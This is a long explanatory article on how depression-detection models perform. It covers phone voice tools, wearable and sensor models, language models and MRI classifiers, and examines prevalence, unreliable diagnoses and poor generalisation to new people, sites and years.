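Suppose a phone tool gives each person a score, and scores in every group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Healthy volunteers average 0, people with severe depression average 2, and the tool flags anyone above 1. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and its AUC is 0.92.

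In a clinic, the depressed patients are less severely ill on average, and their mean score is 1.5. The other patients have anxiety, insomnia or grief, which can also keep people at home and awake at night, and their mean score is 1. With the same threshold, sensitivity falls to 69% and specificity to 50%. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because the AUC is now only 0.64. The unchanged software detects distress, which was a good indicator of depression in the original study only because the other participants felt well.

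### Prevalence

Positive predictive value changes with prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all people whom the tool rightly flags, and the bottom line adds the false alarms.

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested Kintsugi's software, which uses a short voice recording to estimate whether someone would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. They reported a sensitivity of 71.3%, specificity of 73.5% and positive predictive value of 69.3%. Just over 45% of their participants scored 10 or more, whereas they cite a figure of about 8.6% for people in the United States who have major depressive episodes. The table applies the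 formula at both rates, and at 20% for comparison. Each row describes 1,000 people who get a definite answer from the tool.

| Prevalence | Depressed and flagged | Depressed but missed | Not depressed but flagged | Not depressed and cleared | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 321 | 129 | 146 | 404 | 69% |
| 20% | 143 | 57 | 212 | 588 | 40% |
| 8.6% | 61 | 25 | 242 | 672 | 20% |

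In the bottom row, four out of five flags are false alarms. The negative predictive value rises from 76% to 96%, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because 91% of this group aren't depressed. For half of the flags to be right at a prevalence of 8.6%, the tool would need a specificity of about 93% with no loss of sensitivity.

Dividing the sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives 0.713 ÷ 0.265, or about 2.7. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of depression by about 2.7, whatever they were before. That increase might justify asking a patient a few more questions, but it wouldn't justify a diagnosis.

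Predicted risks become inaccurate for the same reason. If a model is well calibrated in a group where 45% are depressed, about 60% of the people it gives a predicted risk of 60% are depressed. In a group where 8.6% are depressed, people with the same recording features would have a risk of about 15%. The developers can correct the predictions if they know the new prevalence, but a clinic that installs the original version will get misleadingly high risks for many people who are not depressed.

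Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the high prevalence in their sample probably raised the positive predictive value. The bottom row is still an illustration rather than a forecast, because the 8.6% figure refers to depressive episodes, while the tool predicted questionnaire scores. It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity would be the same in the new group. The team describe these as generally stable, but in their data sensitivity was 74% for women and 59% for men, while specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. Since more than two-thirds of the participants were women, a practice with mostly male patients should expect different sensitivity and specificity, even at the same prevalence.

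All of these calculations, like the published sensitivity and specificity, leave out the 920 of 4,456 people in the test set who got the indeterminate output "Further Evaluation Recommended". If depressed people were as likely as anyone else to get that output, the tool flagged about 57% of all the depressed people in the test set, rather than 71%.

### Errors in the reference standard

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the diagnoses in the data are correct. Suppose instead that an interview misses 10% of ill people and wrongly diagnoses 10% of well people, and that 100 people out of 1,000 are ill. The interview would diagnose 90 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 well people. A perfect tool would flag only the 90 ill people among those 180, so its measured sensitivity would be 50%. Its measured specificity would be 99%, because it would clear 810 of the 820 people without a diagnosis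 and flag the 10 ill people the interview missed.

Nobody knows the true error rate of a psychiatric interview, since there is no blood test to compare it with. Researchers can, however, have two clinicians interview the same people and see how often they agree. They usually express the result as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

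If two clinicians each diagnose half of their patients with depression, they will agree on 50% of patients by chance. If they actually agree on 64%, kappa is 0.14 ÷ 0.50, or 0.28.

Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes a kappa of 0.28 to the SCID-5, a widely used semi-structured interview. It argues that a model "perfect to the SCID-5" would have a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity. If that is right, regulators could hardly expect a tool to do much better.

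The calculation is roughly right, given the kappa. If half of the patients are ill and each interview errs at a rate *e* in both directions, independently of the other, then two interviews are both right or both wrong with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Putting this rate of agreement into the formula for kappa gives κ = (1 − 2*e*)². For a kappa of 0.28, *e* is about 0.24, so a perfect tool would appear to have a sensitivity and a specificity of about 76%.

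The kappa of 0.28 is the pooled result for major depression in adults from the DSM-5 field trials, where clinicians used their usual interviews followed by a computerised checklist of symptoms, not the SCID-5. Results at the four sites ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two interviews took place between 4 hours and 2 weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, so some patients may also have changed in the meantime.

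Structured interviews are much more reliable. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) pooled 46 studies with 8,146 participants and found a kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders other than substance use. For depressive disorders it was about 0.63 to 0.64, according to NovoPsych's summary of the review, *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*. For the SCID-5, *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* quotes a kappa of at least 0.75 for major depression when a different interviewer repeats the interview. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for another structured interview, but this was for whether people had ever had major depression. The result was the same both times for 54 of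 60 people.

The table shows what a perfect tool would appear to achieve against each of these, under the same assumptions as before.

| Interview and diagnosis | Kappa | Measured sensitivity and specificity of a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| Usual clinical interview, major depression | 0.28 | 76% |
| Standardised interviews pooled, depressive disorders | 0.63–0.64 | 90% |
| SCID-5, major depression | 0.75 or more | 93% or more |
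| DIA-X-5, lifetime major depression | 0.77 | 94% |

Kintsugi's claim is therefore wrong for the SCID-5 interview it cites. Unreliable diagnosis does limit measured accuracy, but the limit against that interview is probably around 90%, not 75%. The field-trial figure also doesn't explain the results of Mazur and colleagues, who compared the voice tool with a questionnaire, not a clinician.

The 90% figure may be somewhat generous. Spectrum effects apply to interviews too, since clinicians diagnose people more consistently when they are clearly ill or clearly well. The organisers of the field trials attribute much of the disagreement about depression to patients with several disorders. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD in the same person, while another puts all the symptoms down to PTSD. They would agree on PTSD, which had a kappa of 0.67 in the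 trials, and disagree on the rest. New wording can't explain the low figure for depression, because the criteria for major depression hadn't changed from the previous edition of the manual. The trials for that edition used structured interviews and carefully selected patients.

A more recent study, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Everyone had the same information, so disagreements reflected differences in judgement rather than in interviewing. Two doctors agreed only about 55% of the time, or 0.48 on a chance-corrected measure with the same scale as kappa. For the one case of depression, 88% of the answers matched the reference diagnosis, compared with between 37% and 54% for the three cases of schizophrenia. A single written case is weak evidence, but it is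 consistent with the idea that clinicians can apply the criteria for depression well enough when the symptoms are clear-cut.

Whether psychiatry should accept a kappa of 0.28 is disputed. The field trial researchers rated values from 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". Before the results came out, critics wrote a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objecting to accepting such values. They pointed out that researchers in a study of children's skin lesions had called 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Boberg and colleagues note that in the 1970s, leading researchers considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

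The limit depends partly on how many patients are ill. If 30% are ill, which is within the range at the field-trial sites, and the interviews diagnose the right number of people overall, a perfect tool would have a measured sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 86% at a kappa of 0.28. Researchers can also raise the limit by interviewing each patient more than once. If three clinicians with the error rate implied by a kappa of 0.28 saw each patient and the majority decided, a perfect tool would match their verdict 86% of the time instead of 76%. This is expensive, but developers can use it to show that the reference standard is lowering a good tool's measured accuracy, if they believe that is the case.

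A change of reference standard can also make a tool look worse at a new site. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 85% of people who are ill and 85% of people who are well, in a group where half are ill. Its measured accuracy would be 78% against interviews with a kappa of 0.65, but 69% against the usual clinical interviews of the field trials. The nine-point drop would be due to the reference standard, not to the tool or the patients.

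These calculations assume that errors are random and independent. If interviewers regularly overlook depression in men who don't talk about their feelings, for example, two of them may agree perfectly and both be wrong. A model trained on their diagnoses can learn to overlook the same men, which will raise its measured accuracy. Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, argues more broadly that a model trained on DSM diagnoses can never be more valid than the clinicians' judgements it learned from. That is too strong for random errors, which partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, so a model could come closer to the truth than any single interview. The argument holds for errors that clinicians share. More interviews of the same kind won't expose those errors, so researchers would need other evidence, such as how the patients were doing three months later.

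## Retesting phone and wearable models on new people, places and years

When researchers have retested phone and wearable models outside their original samples, most have done little better than chance. The most detailed evidence comes from GLOBEM, a public dataset from University of Washington researchers.

*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers undergraduates who were recruited every year from 2018 to 2021 and followed for the ten weeks of the spring term. The four groups had 155, 218, 137 and 195 members. Some students took part more than once, so the 705 person-years of data come from 497 people. An app recorded each student's location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep.

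The labels came from two questionnaires. Every week, students answered the PHQ-4, which has two questions about depression and two about anxiety, and at the end of term they completed the Beck Depression Inventory-II. The researchers counted a score above 2 on the PHQ-4, or above 13 on the Beck inventory, as depression. This made 47% of the weekly reports and 40% of the end-of-term reports positive. "Depression" here means at least mild distress, and a student who was only anxious about exams could qualify on the PHQ-4.

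The team rebuilt nine published algorithms for detecting depression, including one by Saeb and colleagues, and added nine deep-learning methods in 16 versions. Most of these use domain generalisation, which means training a model on varied data in a way that favours patterns common to all of it. Every algorithm could use the four weeks of data before each questionnaire.

For the same-year test, the researchers trained each algorithm on the first 80% of every student's data and tested it on the remaining 20%. For the new-year test, they trained on three years and tested on the fourth. For the pandemic test, they trained on 2018 and 2019 and tested on 2020 and 2021, then swapped the two pairs. They also ran a test on returning students alone, training on one year's data and testing on another's.

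The table gives the balanced accuracy of four algorithms and averages calculated from the full results. The contextual rules, an earlier algorithm by Xu, look for combinations of behaviour, time and place. The sensor ensemble, by Chikersal and colleagues, trains a model for each sensor and combines them. Reorder, also from Xu's group, is a deep-learning method whose training includes putting shuffled stretches of data back in order.

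| Algorithm | Same year | New year | Across the pandemic | Returning students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and screen use (Saeb) | 55.7% | 53.6% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| Contextual rules (Xu) | 69.1% | 50.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| Sensor ensemble (Chikersal) | 64.9% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Reorder (Xu) | 62.6% | 54.7% | 52.5% | 57.3% |
| Average of the nine earlier algorithms | 58.6% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 52.0% |
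| Average of the 16 deep-learning versions | 54.5% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

Since 50% is chance, Xu and colleagues conclude that the algorithms "can barely generalize across datasets". Reorder's 54.7% was the best result on a new year. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity were both 54.7%, and 100 people in a group of 1,000 were depressed. It would correctly flag 55 of them, miss 45, and wrongly flag 408 of the other 900. About 12% of the people it flagged would be depressed, compared with 10% of the whole group.

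The same-year figures are a poor guide to accuracy on new students because the same people appear in the training and test data, so a model could score well by recognising them. To test how distinctive each person's data are, Xu and colleagues trained a random forest on 50 days of data from each participant to identify which of the 705 person-years another day came from. It was right 46% of the time, compared with about once in 700 by chance. The four-week windows before consecutive weekly questionnaires also overlap, so some test inputs probably shared up to three weeks of data with training inputs.

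The fall from 69.1% to 50.2% therefore exaggerates how much real ability the contextual rules lost, since they may have had little to begin with. The new-year results are still near chance, even though the test was fairly easy. Every group attended the same university, took part at the same time of year and used the same app and brand of tracker. Some students in the held-out year had also taken part in the training years. A clinic's patients would differ from the training sample in more ways than these students did.

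Several features still correlated with depression scores in the same direction in all four years. The strongest were short sleep and frequent unlocking of the phone at night, with correlations above 0.1. In the small location studies of 2015 and 2016, correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.63 in absolute value. The comparison is rough because the features and questionnaires differ, but such a decline is expected when early results come from a few dozen people.

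Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, used a group of AI agents to search wearable data for possible biomarkers. In GLOBEM, students who fell asleep at more variable times tended to have higher depression scores (r = 0.126). In a separate dataset of 7,497 people, variation in how long people slept correlated with depression (r = 0.252).

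Related signals in two datasets are good evidence that irregular sleep is linked to depression. But correlations of that size give AUCs of only about 0.56 and 0.62, assuming the measures are normally distributed and half of the people count as depressed. Kim and colleagues found that adding such features to a demographic model explained a further 4% of the variation in depression. Clinicians who reviewed the candidate markers gave higher ratings for validity than for added clinical value or their own confidence to act on the findings.

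### Other countries and other situations

An earlier study by Xu's group, using data from more than one institution, found that models trained at one institution did not work well at another. Meegahapola and colleagues collected phone data and mood reports from 678 people in eight countries. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (Sahu, Gupta and Lone, 2025) summarises their finding that the mood models performed poorly on people from other countries, and also on people from the country that supplied the training data. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a model loses in a new country, because these models had little accuracy to lose.

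Sahu and colleagues ran their own test on anxiety, using sensors that record the heart's electrical activity and the skin's electrical conductivity, which increases with sweat. They had 111 students in India give a speech, join a group discussion and sit an interview. After each activity, the students rated their anxiety on five questions. The researchers then tested whether the models could distinguish anxious students from calm ones.

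When the researchers trained and tested models on the same activity, the best AUC was 0.82. When they trained on one activity and tested on another, the best AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.62, even though the students were the same. This may be partly because speaking for several minutes can raise anyone's heart rate, so a pattern in the sensor data that indicates anxiety in someone listening to a discussion may only indicate talking in someone giving a speech.

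The team then tested models trained on their own data on two public datasets from richer countries, and vice versa. One of the public datasets has only 15 participants. The best AUC averaged 0.62 for models trained on speeches in one group and tested on speeches in another. At that level, the models identified 60% of the anxious cases and correctly ruled out 60% of the rest. Other pairings of datasets and activities averaged 0.67. The better result for mismatched activities is odd. It could be chance, given the small samples, or the stressful tasks in the public datasets may have been easier to tell from rest.

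All of these AUCs are probably higher than a model chosen in advance would achieve. For each pairing of training and test data, the researchers tried 186 models, combining six types of classifier with 31 sets of features, and these figures are from the best ones.

### Why the models fail to transfer

The same behaviour can have different causes. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, imagine two students who both go out less during the day, use their phones late at night and sleep badly. One is withdrawing into depression, while the other has exams and will soon return to normal. Summaries of their data for the week could be almost identical. A model trained on students in an exam term might learn to ignore this pattern, and then miss depression in people without exams.

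Depression can also change behaviour in opposite ways, making some patients sleep much more than usual and giving others insomnia. Suppose half of a group sleep two hours longer when they are depressed and the other half sleep two hours less. The average change is zero, so a model that fits a single relationship between sleep and depression will find nothing, even though every patient's sleep changes by two hours. If instead nine in ten people in the original sample have insomnia, the model will learn that short sleep means depression, and it will be wrong about most patients in a clinic where oversleeping is common.

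Sun, Folarin and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in Using mHealth Data From Smartphones and Wearable Devices*, looked for such differences among 479 people with recurrent depression in RADAR, a European remote monitoring project. The participants were recruited in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam before the pandemic. They led very different lives from the GLOBEM students. Their median age was 50, fewer than half were employed and about a fifth had retired.

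The researchers extracted 21 features from each patient's phone and Fitbit data and compared them with scores on the PHQ-8, which the patients answered through an app every two weeks. The patients fell into three clusters based on how their behaviour changed between periods with high scores and periods with low ones. A single rule for how behaviour changes in depression would therefore describe some of them badly, even though all had the same diagnosis.

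Sun and colleagues also found that the time at which people fell asleep was more closely related to differences in depression between patients, while time spent awake during the night was better at tracking changes within a patient. A model that learned mainly from differences between people could therefore rely on when they fell asleep, and respond poorly when a particular patient started to get worse.

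Routines also change for everyone at once. GLOBEM's 2020 group began just after the United States went into lockdown, and the students' daily steps fell by nearly half compared with earlier years. They also visited fewer places and spent more time on their phones. Yet the share of reports showing at least mild symptoms varied little across the four years, with a standard deviation under 3 percentage points for either questionnaire.

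Suppose, for example, that before the lockdown, depressed students average 6,000 steps a day and other students 8,000, both with a standard deviation of 2,000. A tool that flags anyone below 7,000 has a sensitivity and specificity of 69%. If everyone's steps then fall by half, the averages become 3,000 and 4,000, and the tool flags almost everyone. Its balanced accuracy drops to 50%, although depressed students still walk less than the others and the AUC hasn't changed.

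A developer could repair that tool by lowering the threshold to 3,500. A general fall in steps is unlikely to explain GLOBEM's failures, because the dataset includes versions of every feature scaled to each student's usual range, which should remove most of such a fall. The pandemic was also only a small part of the problem. On average, the algorithms did about as badly in the new-year test as in the pandemic test, though scores so close to 50% had little room to get worse.

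Even without a lockdown, groups of students differ in ways a model can detect. Xu and colleagues trained a small random forest on daily data from 100 users, and it identified which of the four years a day came from with 91% accuracy. Scaling the features to each person's range made the years harder to tell apart, but they remained distinguishable. A depression model can easily learn patterns that are specific to one year's students and useless for the next.

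The labels can also shift. The 2018 students didn't take the PHQ-4, so Xu and colleagues had to use another questionnaire for that year. Groups may also answer the same question differently. If students in one country are less willing to admit feeling hopeless, the same level of depression will produce lower scores there. Missing data and differences between phones add to these problems.

### Personal baselines and what they cost

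One response is to compare people with their own past. A personal baseline records what is usual for someone, so that a night nurse isn't mistaken for ill because she sleeps during the day. A developer can also personalise the model itself by training it partly on that person's questionnaire answers. Adler and colleagues found that such models did better than general ones. The link between later symptoms and unusually long hours at home also supports comparing people with themselves.

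Xu and colleagues noticed that several algorithms did better on returning students than in the other tests across years, and suggest that changes in one person over time may be easier to handle than differences between people. Reorder improved from 54.7% on a new year to 57.3% on returning students, but the average across all nine earlier algorithms and 16 deep-learning versions rose only from 51.3% to 52.0%. The accuracy of the contextual rules fell from 69.1% within a year to 49.4% for the same students in a different year.

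Data on how someone behaved a year ago is evidently not enough. Students move house, switch courses and make new friends, and any of these can change their baseline. A personal model probably needs recent data, so users would have to keep filling in questionnaires as well as supplying sensor readings.

Learning how much someone normally varies also takes time. Sun and colleagues found that most features needed at least 8 days of data in a two-week window to give a reliable value, with a range of 2 to 12 days depending on the feature. A tool needs several such windows to measure this variation, preferably from a time when the person was well. Someone who installs it because they already feel depressed can't provide that. Their first month of data would make the depression look normal, and the tool might treat recovery as unusual.

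It is harder still to learn whether a change in behaviour is a good or bad sign for a particular person. Sleeping ten hours instead of eight could be a bad sign for one person and a good sign for another. To tell which, developers need questionnaire scores from when the person was depressed and when they were well, but patients may not supply many. RADAR's participants stayed in the study for a median of 312 days, long enough for about 22 fortnightly questionnaires, but completed a median of nine.

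Models based on writing have similar needs. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared individual and group models of teenagers' daily mood, using 7,680 written responses from 97 teenagers, or about 79 each. A new user of an individual model would have to write and rate a similar number of entries, or accept predictions based on fewer.

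Personalisation is therefore a poor fit for screening, because a person who has answered enough questionnaires to train the model has already been screened several times. The phone's predictions are useful only if they add something to those answers. In Adler and colleagues' study they didn't, since repeating each person's first questionnaire score worked better. A better use is to monitor patients with a history of depression between appointments, when nobody is asking them how they feel. Even there, the model has to detect a change from the last known score, because assuming that nothing has changed will often be right.

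### Language models that read sensor data

Fan and colleagues try to avoid the baseline problem by putting the data into words. Their system, TimeSRL, uses Qwen3-4B, a small language model that anyone can download. The model reads two weeks of daily figures on sleep, steps, phone use and location, and writes a summary of the main patterns. It then predicts a score from the summary alone. The researchers expect a phrase such as "sleep became more irregular in the second week" to mean much the same for different groups, even if one group usually sleeps an hour longer.

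Nobody has written model summaries for it to copy, so the researchers train it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For each fortnight in the training data, the model writes several summaries and makes a prediction from each. Every prediction earns a reward:

*r* = exp(−(*p* − *y*)² ÷ 2*σ*²)

Here *p* is the predicted score, *y* is the person's actual score, and *σ* sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If *σ* were 1, the reward would be 1 for an exact prediction, 0.61 for an error of one point and 0.14 for an error of two points. The software compares each reward with the average for that fortnight, then adjusts the model to make the better summaries and predictions more likely.

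A clinician could read the summary to see what a prediction was based on, which isn't possible with most sensor models. But the reward depends only on the score, so an inaccurate summary that produces the right answer gets the same reward as an accurate one. Someone would have to check the summaries against the data before a clinician relied on them.

Fan and colleagues tested TimeSRL on GLOBEM data from 2019 to 2021, training on two years and testing on the third. They predicted anxiety and depression scores separately. Each score comes from one half of the PHQ-4 and runs from 0 to 6. The table gives average errors for anxiety across the three held-out years.

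| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| TimeSRL | 1.24 |
| Best earlier method without a language model | 1.28 |
| Reorder | 1.29 |
| Linear regression | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.0 without extra training | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-4B without extra training | 2.22 |

Training cut the error of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by 44%, and the trained model beat GPT-5.0, a much larger model that OpenAI has since replaced. But it improved on the best method without a language model by only 0.04 of a point, or 3%. For depression, TimeSRL's error was 3.2% to 9.6% lower than that of methods without language models. These gains were statistically significant but too small to matter to a patient.

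It is also unclear how much any of these methods learned from the sensors. The anxiety comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to predict the same score for everyone. In an invented set of 100 reports, suppose 20 have a score of 0, 20 have 1, 28 have 2, 12 have 3, 10 have 4, 4 have 5 and 6 have 6. Predicting 2 every time would give an average error of 1.28, as good as the best of the older methods in the table. The real scores may be distributed differently, but an error of 1.24 is hard to interpret without that baseline.

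Fan and colleagues say the three years had no participants in common. But GLOBEM's groups for those years list 550 participants in total, and the whole dataset contains only 497 people, so at least 53 of the 550 entries must be returning students. If the researchers didn't remove them, some people were in both the training and the test data.

Their more promising result came when they trained TimeSRL on one dataset and tested it on another, College Experience, which follows college students with different software, and then did the reverse. It beat the other methods in every comparison and did about as well as when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. Summaries in words may therefore carry over to new datasets better than raw numbers. So far, though, TimeSRL has shown only a modest ability to predict questionnaire scores, and only among students.

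### Language models that read what people type

Other researchers give language models the text that people type, which may contain more direct evidence of mood than step counts. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* (2025) reports a small study of adolescents with anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure. Behavioral activation therapy encourages patients to become more active. A language model rated how active the teenagers were from their short written responses, and its ratings agreed to some extent with a standard questionnaire. The ratings were also higher when the teenagers visited more places and spent less time at home, but they had no clear relationship with distance from home.

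Ordinary messages are harder to interpret. A teenager who types that homework is killing her is probably not suicidal. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026) describes a word list designed for young people's typing. Trained coders labelled more than 170,000 entries from two groups of teenagers at high risk of suicide, and another 54,000 from a somewhat younger, lower-risk group. The word list found suicide-related text better than GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model given only a few examples, though newer models may well do better. The researchers also read all 8,247 entries the list flagged in one of the groups, partly to separate real suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration.

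In September 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that large language models can analyse teenagers' smartphone data and predict depressed moods within days (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Smartphones and Teen Depression*, 2026). Isaac Treves, who led the study, emphasises how quickly AI can analyse what teenagers type. The team is developing an app that would respond to a prediction by nudging the teenager towards more positive thought patterns.

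A mood forecast has to beat the prediction that tomorrow will be like today, which can be surprisingly accurate. For example, a teenager might be depressed on 20% of days, with a 60% chance of being depressed the day after a depressed day and a 10% chance after any other day. Predicting that each day will be like the one before would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. A language model that achieved 75% for this teenager would add nothing to asking her once a day how she felt. It would also need to exceed 75% for teenagers from other cohorts, whose slang and jokes weren't in its training data.

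## Retesting brain-imaging models in large and multi-site samples

Published accuracies for recognising depression from MRI scans range from 53% to 91%, according to *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024). The most extreme figures came from small test samples, while results from large samples tended towards 60%. The retracted study of suicidal thoughts, which reported 91% accuracy in 34 people, fits this pattern. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) cites another example, a study that reached 75% in a small sample but only 54% in UK Biobank, a very large British research database.

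### Four million models

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024) tested machine learning under conditions about as favorable as could reasonably be expected. They studied 856 people with current or past major depression and 945 healthy controls in the German cities of Marburg and Münster. Every diagnosis came from a structured clinical interview. According to the study's supplement, the two sites had different Siemens scanners but matched their settings as closely as they could.

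The team used four kinds of scan. Structural MRI measures the size and shape of brain regions, and diffusion imaging traces the fibres that connect them. Resting-state functional MRI records how activity in different regions rises and falls while a person lies still. During the fourth scan, participants matched pictures of angry and fearful faces. The team also calculated a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.

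They then trained and tested 4 million models, which creates another risk, that the best model looks accurate only by luck. If researchers tested 1,000 useless models on the same 180 people, and the models' errors were independent, the best would be right about 62% of the time.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by keeping the choice of model separate from the final test. Winter and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups and set one aside. They split the remaining participants into ten smaller groups to compare settings, then tested the best-performing version on the group they had set aside. They repeated this until each of the original ten groups had served as the final test.

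Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, depending on the scan and the type of model. Winter and colleagues had reported the same range from 2.4 million models in a 2023 preprint, so the extra 1.6 million models didn't raise the highest average accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracies from the preprint.

| Information given to the model | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Resting-state connections between regions | 61.5% |
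| Strength of slow fluctuations at rest, vote among all models | 62.0% |
| All scan types, features merged | 57.2% |
| All scan types, majority vote | 61.1% |
| Polygenic risk score | 58.4% |
| Questionnaire on childhood maltreatment | 70.5% |
| Questionnaire on social support | 70.6% |

Suppose a clinic used a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 62% on 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed. The model would flag 62 of the 100, along with 342 of the 900 who were not depressed. About 15% of the people it flagged would be depressed, compared with 10% of the whole group.

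Combining the scans should have helped if each contained different information. If 11 models were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 75% of the time. The actual vote did no better than the best single scan. Winter and colleagues suggest that the models either had learned too little for combining them to help or tended to make the same predictions. They favour the second explanation because the more accurate models' predictions were correlated.

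The two questionnaires distinguished depressed people more accurately than any of the scans did. Depressed people may remember their childhood as worse than it was or feel less supported than they are, so the answers could partly reflect the illness. That would be a problem for a study of what causes depression, but less of one for a diagnostic tool. Neither questionnaire is accurate enough for diagnosis, but both cost far less than an MRI scan.

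Some patients had recovered by the time of the scan, which might have made the group too mixed to classify well. However, restricting the analysis to the 599 patients who still had symptoms, or to those with repeated episodes, raised the best accuracy only to 61.7%. Separate models for men, for women and for people aged 24 to 28 did no better. The model was right somewhat more often about severely ill patients, but it was also right more often about patients taking more psychiatric medication, so some of what it detected may have been the effects of treatment.

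The findings also held in a partial replication that used structural scans from an independent group of 362 patients and 836 controls in Münster. Everyone in the main study was free of major physical illness, and the controls had no history of psychiatric illness. The researchers also excluded people who identified as non-Caucasian, because the project had originally focused on genetics. The results may not apply to other populations, but a clinic's patients would probably be harder to classify than this group.

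### Correcting for unreliable diagnoses and scans

Unreliable diagnoses and noisy scans can hide a real relationship. The preprint estimates how much accuracy they might have cost, using a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √*ρ*

The correlation between predicted and actual diagnoses is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The reliability *ρ* also has a maximum of 1. When half of the sample are patients and the model labels half of the sample as patients, the correlation is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a balanced accuracy of 61.5% gives a correlation of 0.23.

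Winter and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.28 for the diagnosis. Dividing 0.23 by √0.28 gives about 0.43. Converting back gives a balanced accuracy of about 72%, which is what the same predictions would have achieved if every diagnosis had been correct.

But the kappa of 0.28 comes from the DSM-5 field trials, which used usual clinical interviews. The German participants had structured interviews, which have a pooled kappa of about 0.64 for depressive disorders. The table includes the preprint's figures and two added calculations that use 0.64.

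| Assumed reliability | Balanced accuracy after correction |
|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% |
| Diagnosis 0.28 (preprint) | 71.8% |
| Scans 0.5 (preprint) | 66.3% |
| Diagnosis 0.64 | 64% |
| Diagnosis 0.64 and scans 0.5 | 70% |

Unreliable diagnoses probably lower the model's performance by only about three percentage points. Adding generous assumptions about the scans would still leave the model roughly level with the two questionnaires. The final paper also concludes that simulating perfect reliability did not significantly improve performance.

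The correction adjusts the predictions of models already trained on imperfect data, so it can't show whether better scans and diagnoses would have produced better models. According to the preprint, better scans probably would not have, because the more reliable types of MRI measurement didn't give more accurate models.

### How a model can learn the scanner

Pooling scans from many hospitals gives researchers larger samples, but differences between the hospitals can inflate a model's accuracy. MRI scanners vary in make, magnet strength and settings, which affects the measurements. If one hospital scanned mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, a model can score well by detecting which hospital a scan came from.

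Belov and colleagues used data from ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans. The data included 152 measures of brain structure from 2,288 people with depression and 3,077 controls in 30 cohorts. In the SHIP-T0 cohort, 25% of participants had depression, compared with 61% in the MPIP cohort. A rule that ignored the brain and labeled everyone in MPIP as depressed and everyone in SHIP-T0 as healthy would be correct for 61% of MPIP participants and 75% of SHIP-T0 participants.

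| | Depressed | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| MPIP, all labelled depressed | 337 | 211 |
| SHIP-T0, all labelled healthy | 310 | 919 |

This rule correctly classifies 337 of the 647 patients and 919 of the 1,130 controls, for a balanced accuracy of 67%, but it would be useless at a third hospital.

The same rule can be applied across all 30 cohorts. Labelling everyone in a cohort as depressed if its share of patients was above the overall 43%, and as healthy otherwise, also gives a balanced accuracy of 67%. The best of the eight models that Belov and colleagues trained on brain measures reached 64% when every cohort appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could have achieved that accuracy without learning anything about depression.

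When the team kept whole cohorts out of the training data, the best accuracy was 53%. Other checks suggest that the scanner caused the drop. A model trained to identify the cohort was much more accurate than the models trained to identify depression, and identifying the scanner type was easier still. When the researchers equalised the numbers of patients and controls within each cohort, accuracy with mixed cohorts fell from 61% to 53%.

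They also tried ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts each site's measurements so that their averages and spreads match those of the other sites. They had expected it to improve accuracy, but accuracy with mixed cohorts fell to about 52% because the models could no longer distinguish the sites.

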